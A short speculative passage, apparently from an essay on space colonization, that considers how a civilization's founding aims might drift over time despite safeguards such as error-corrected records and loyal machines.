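Error-corrected records and loyal machines might limit these changes. Where these safeguards failed, the settlers' descendants might live under tyrannies or democracies, or might be machines that felt nothing. The civilization could survive these changes with no members who shared the aims of the people who launched the first ships.
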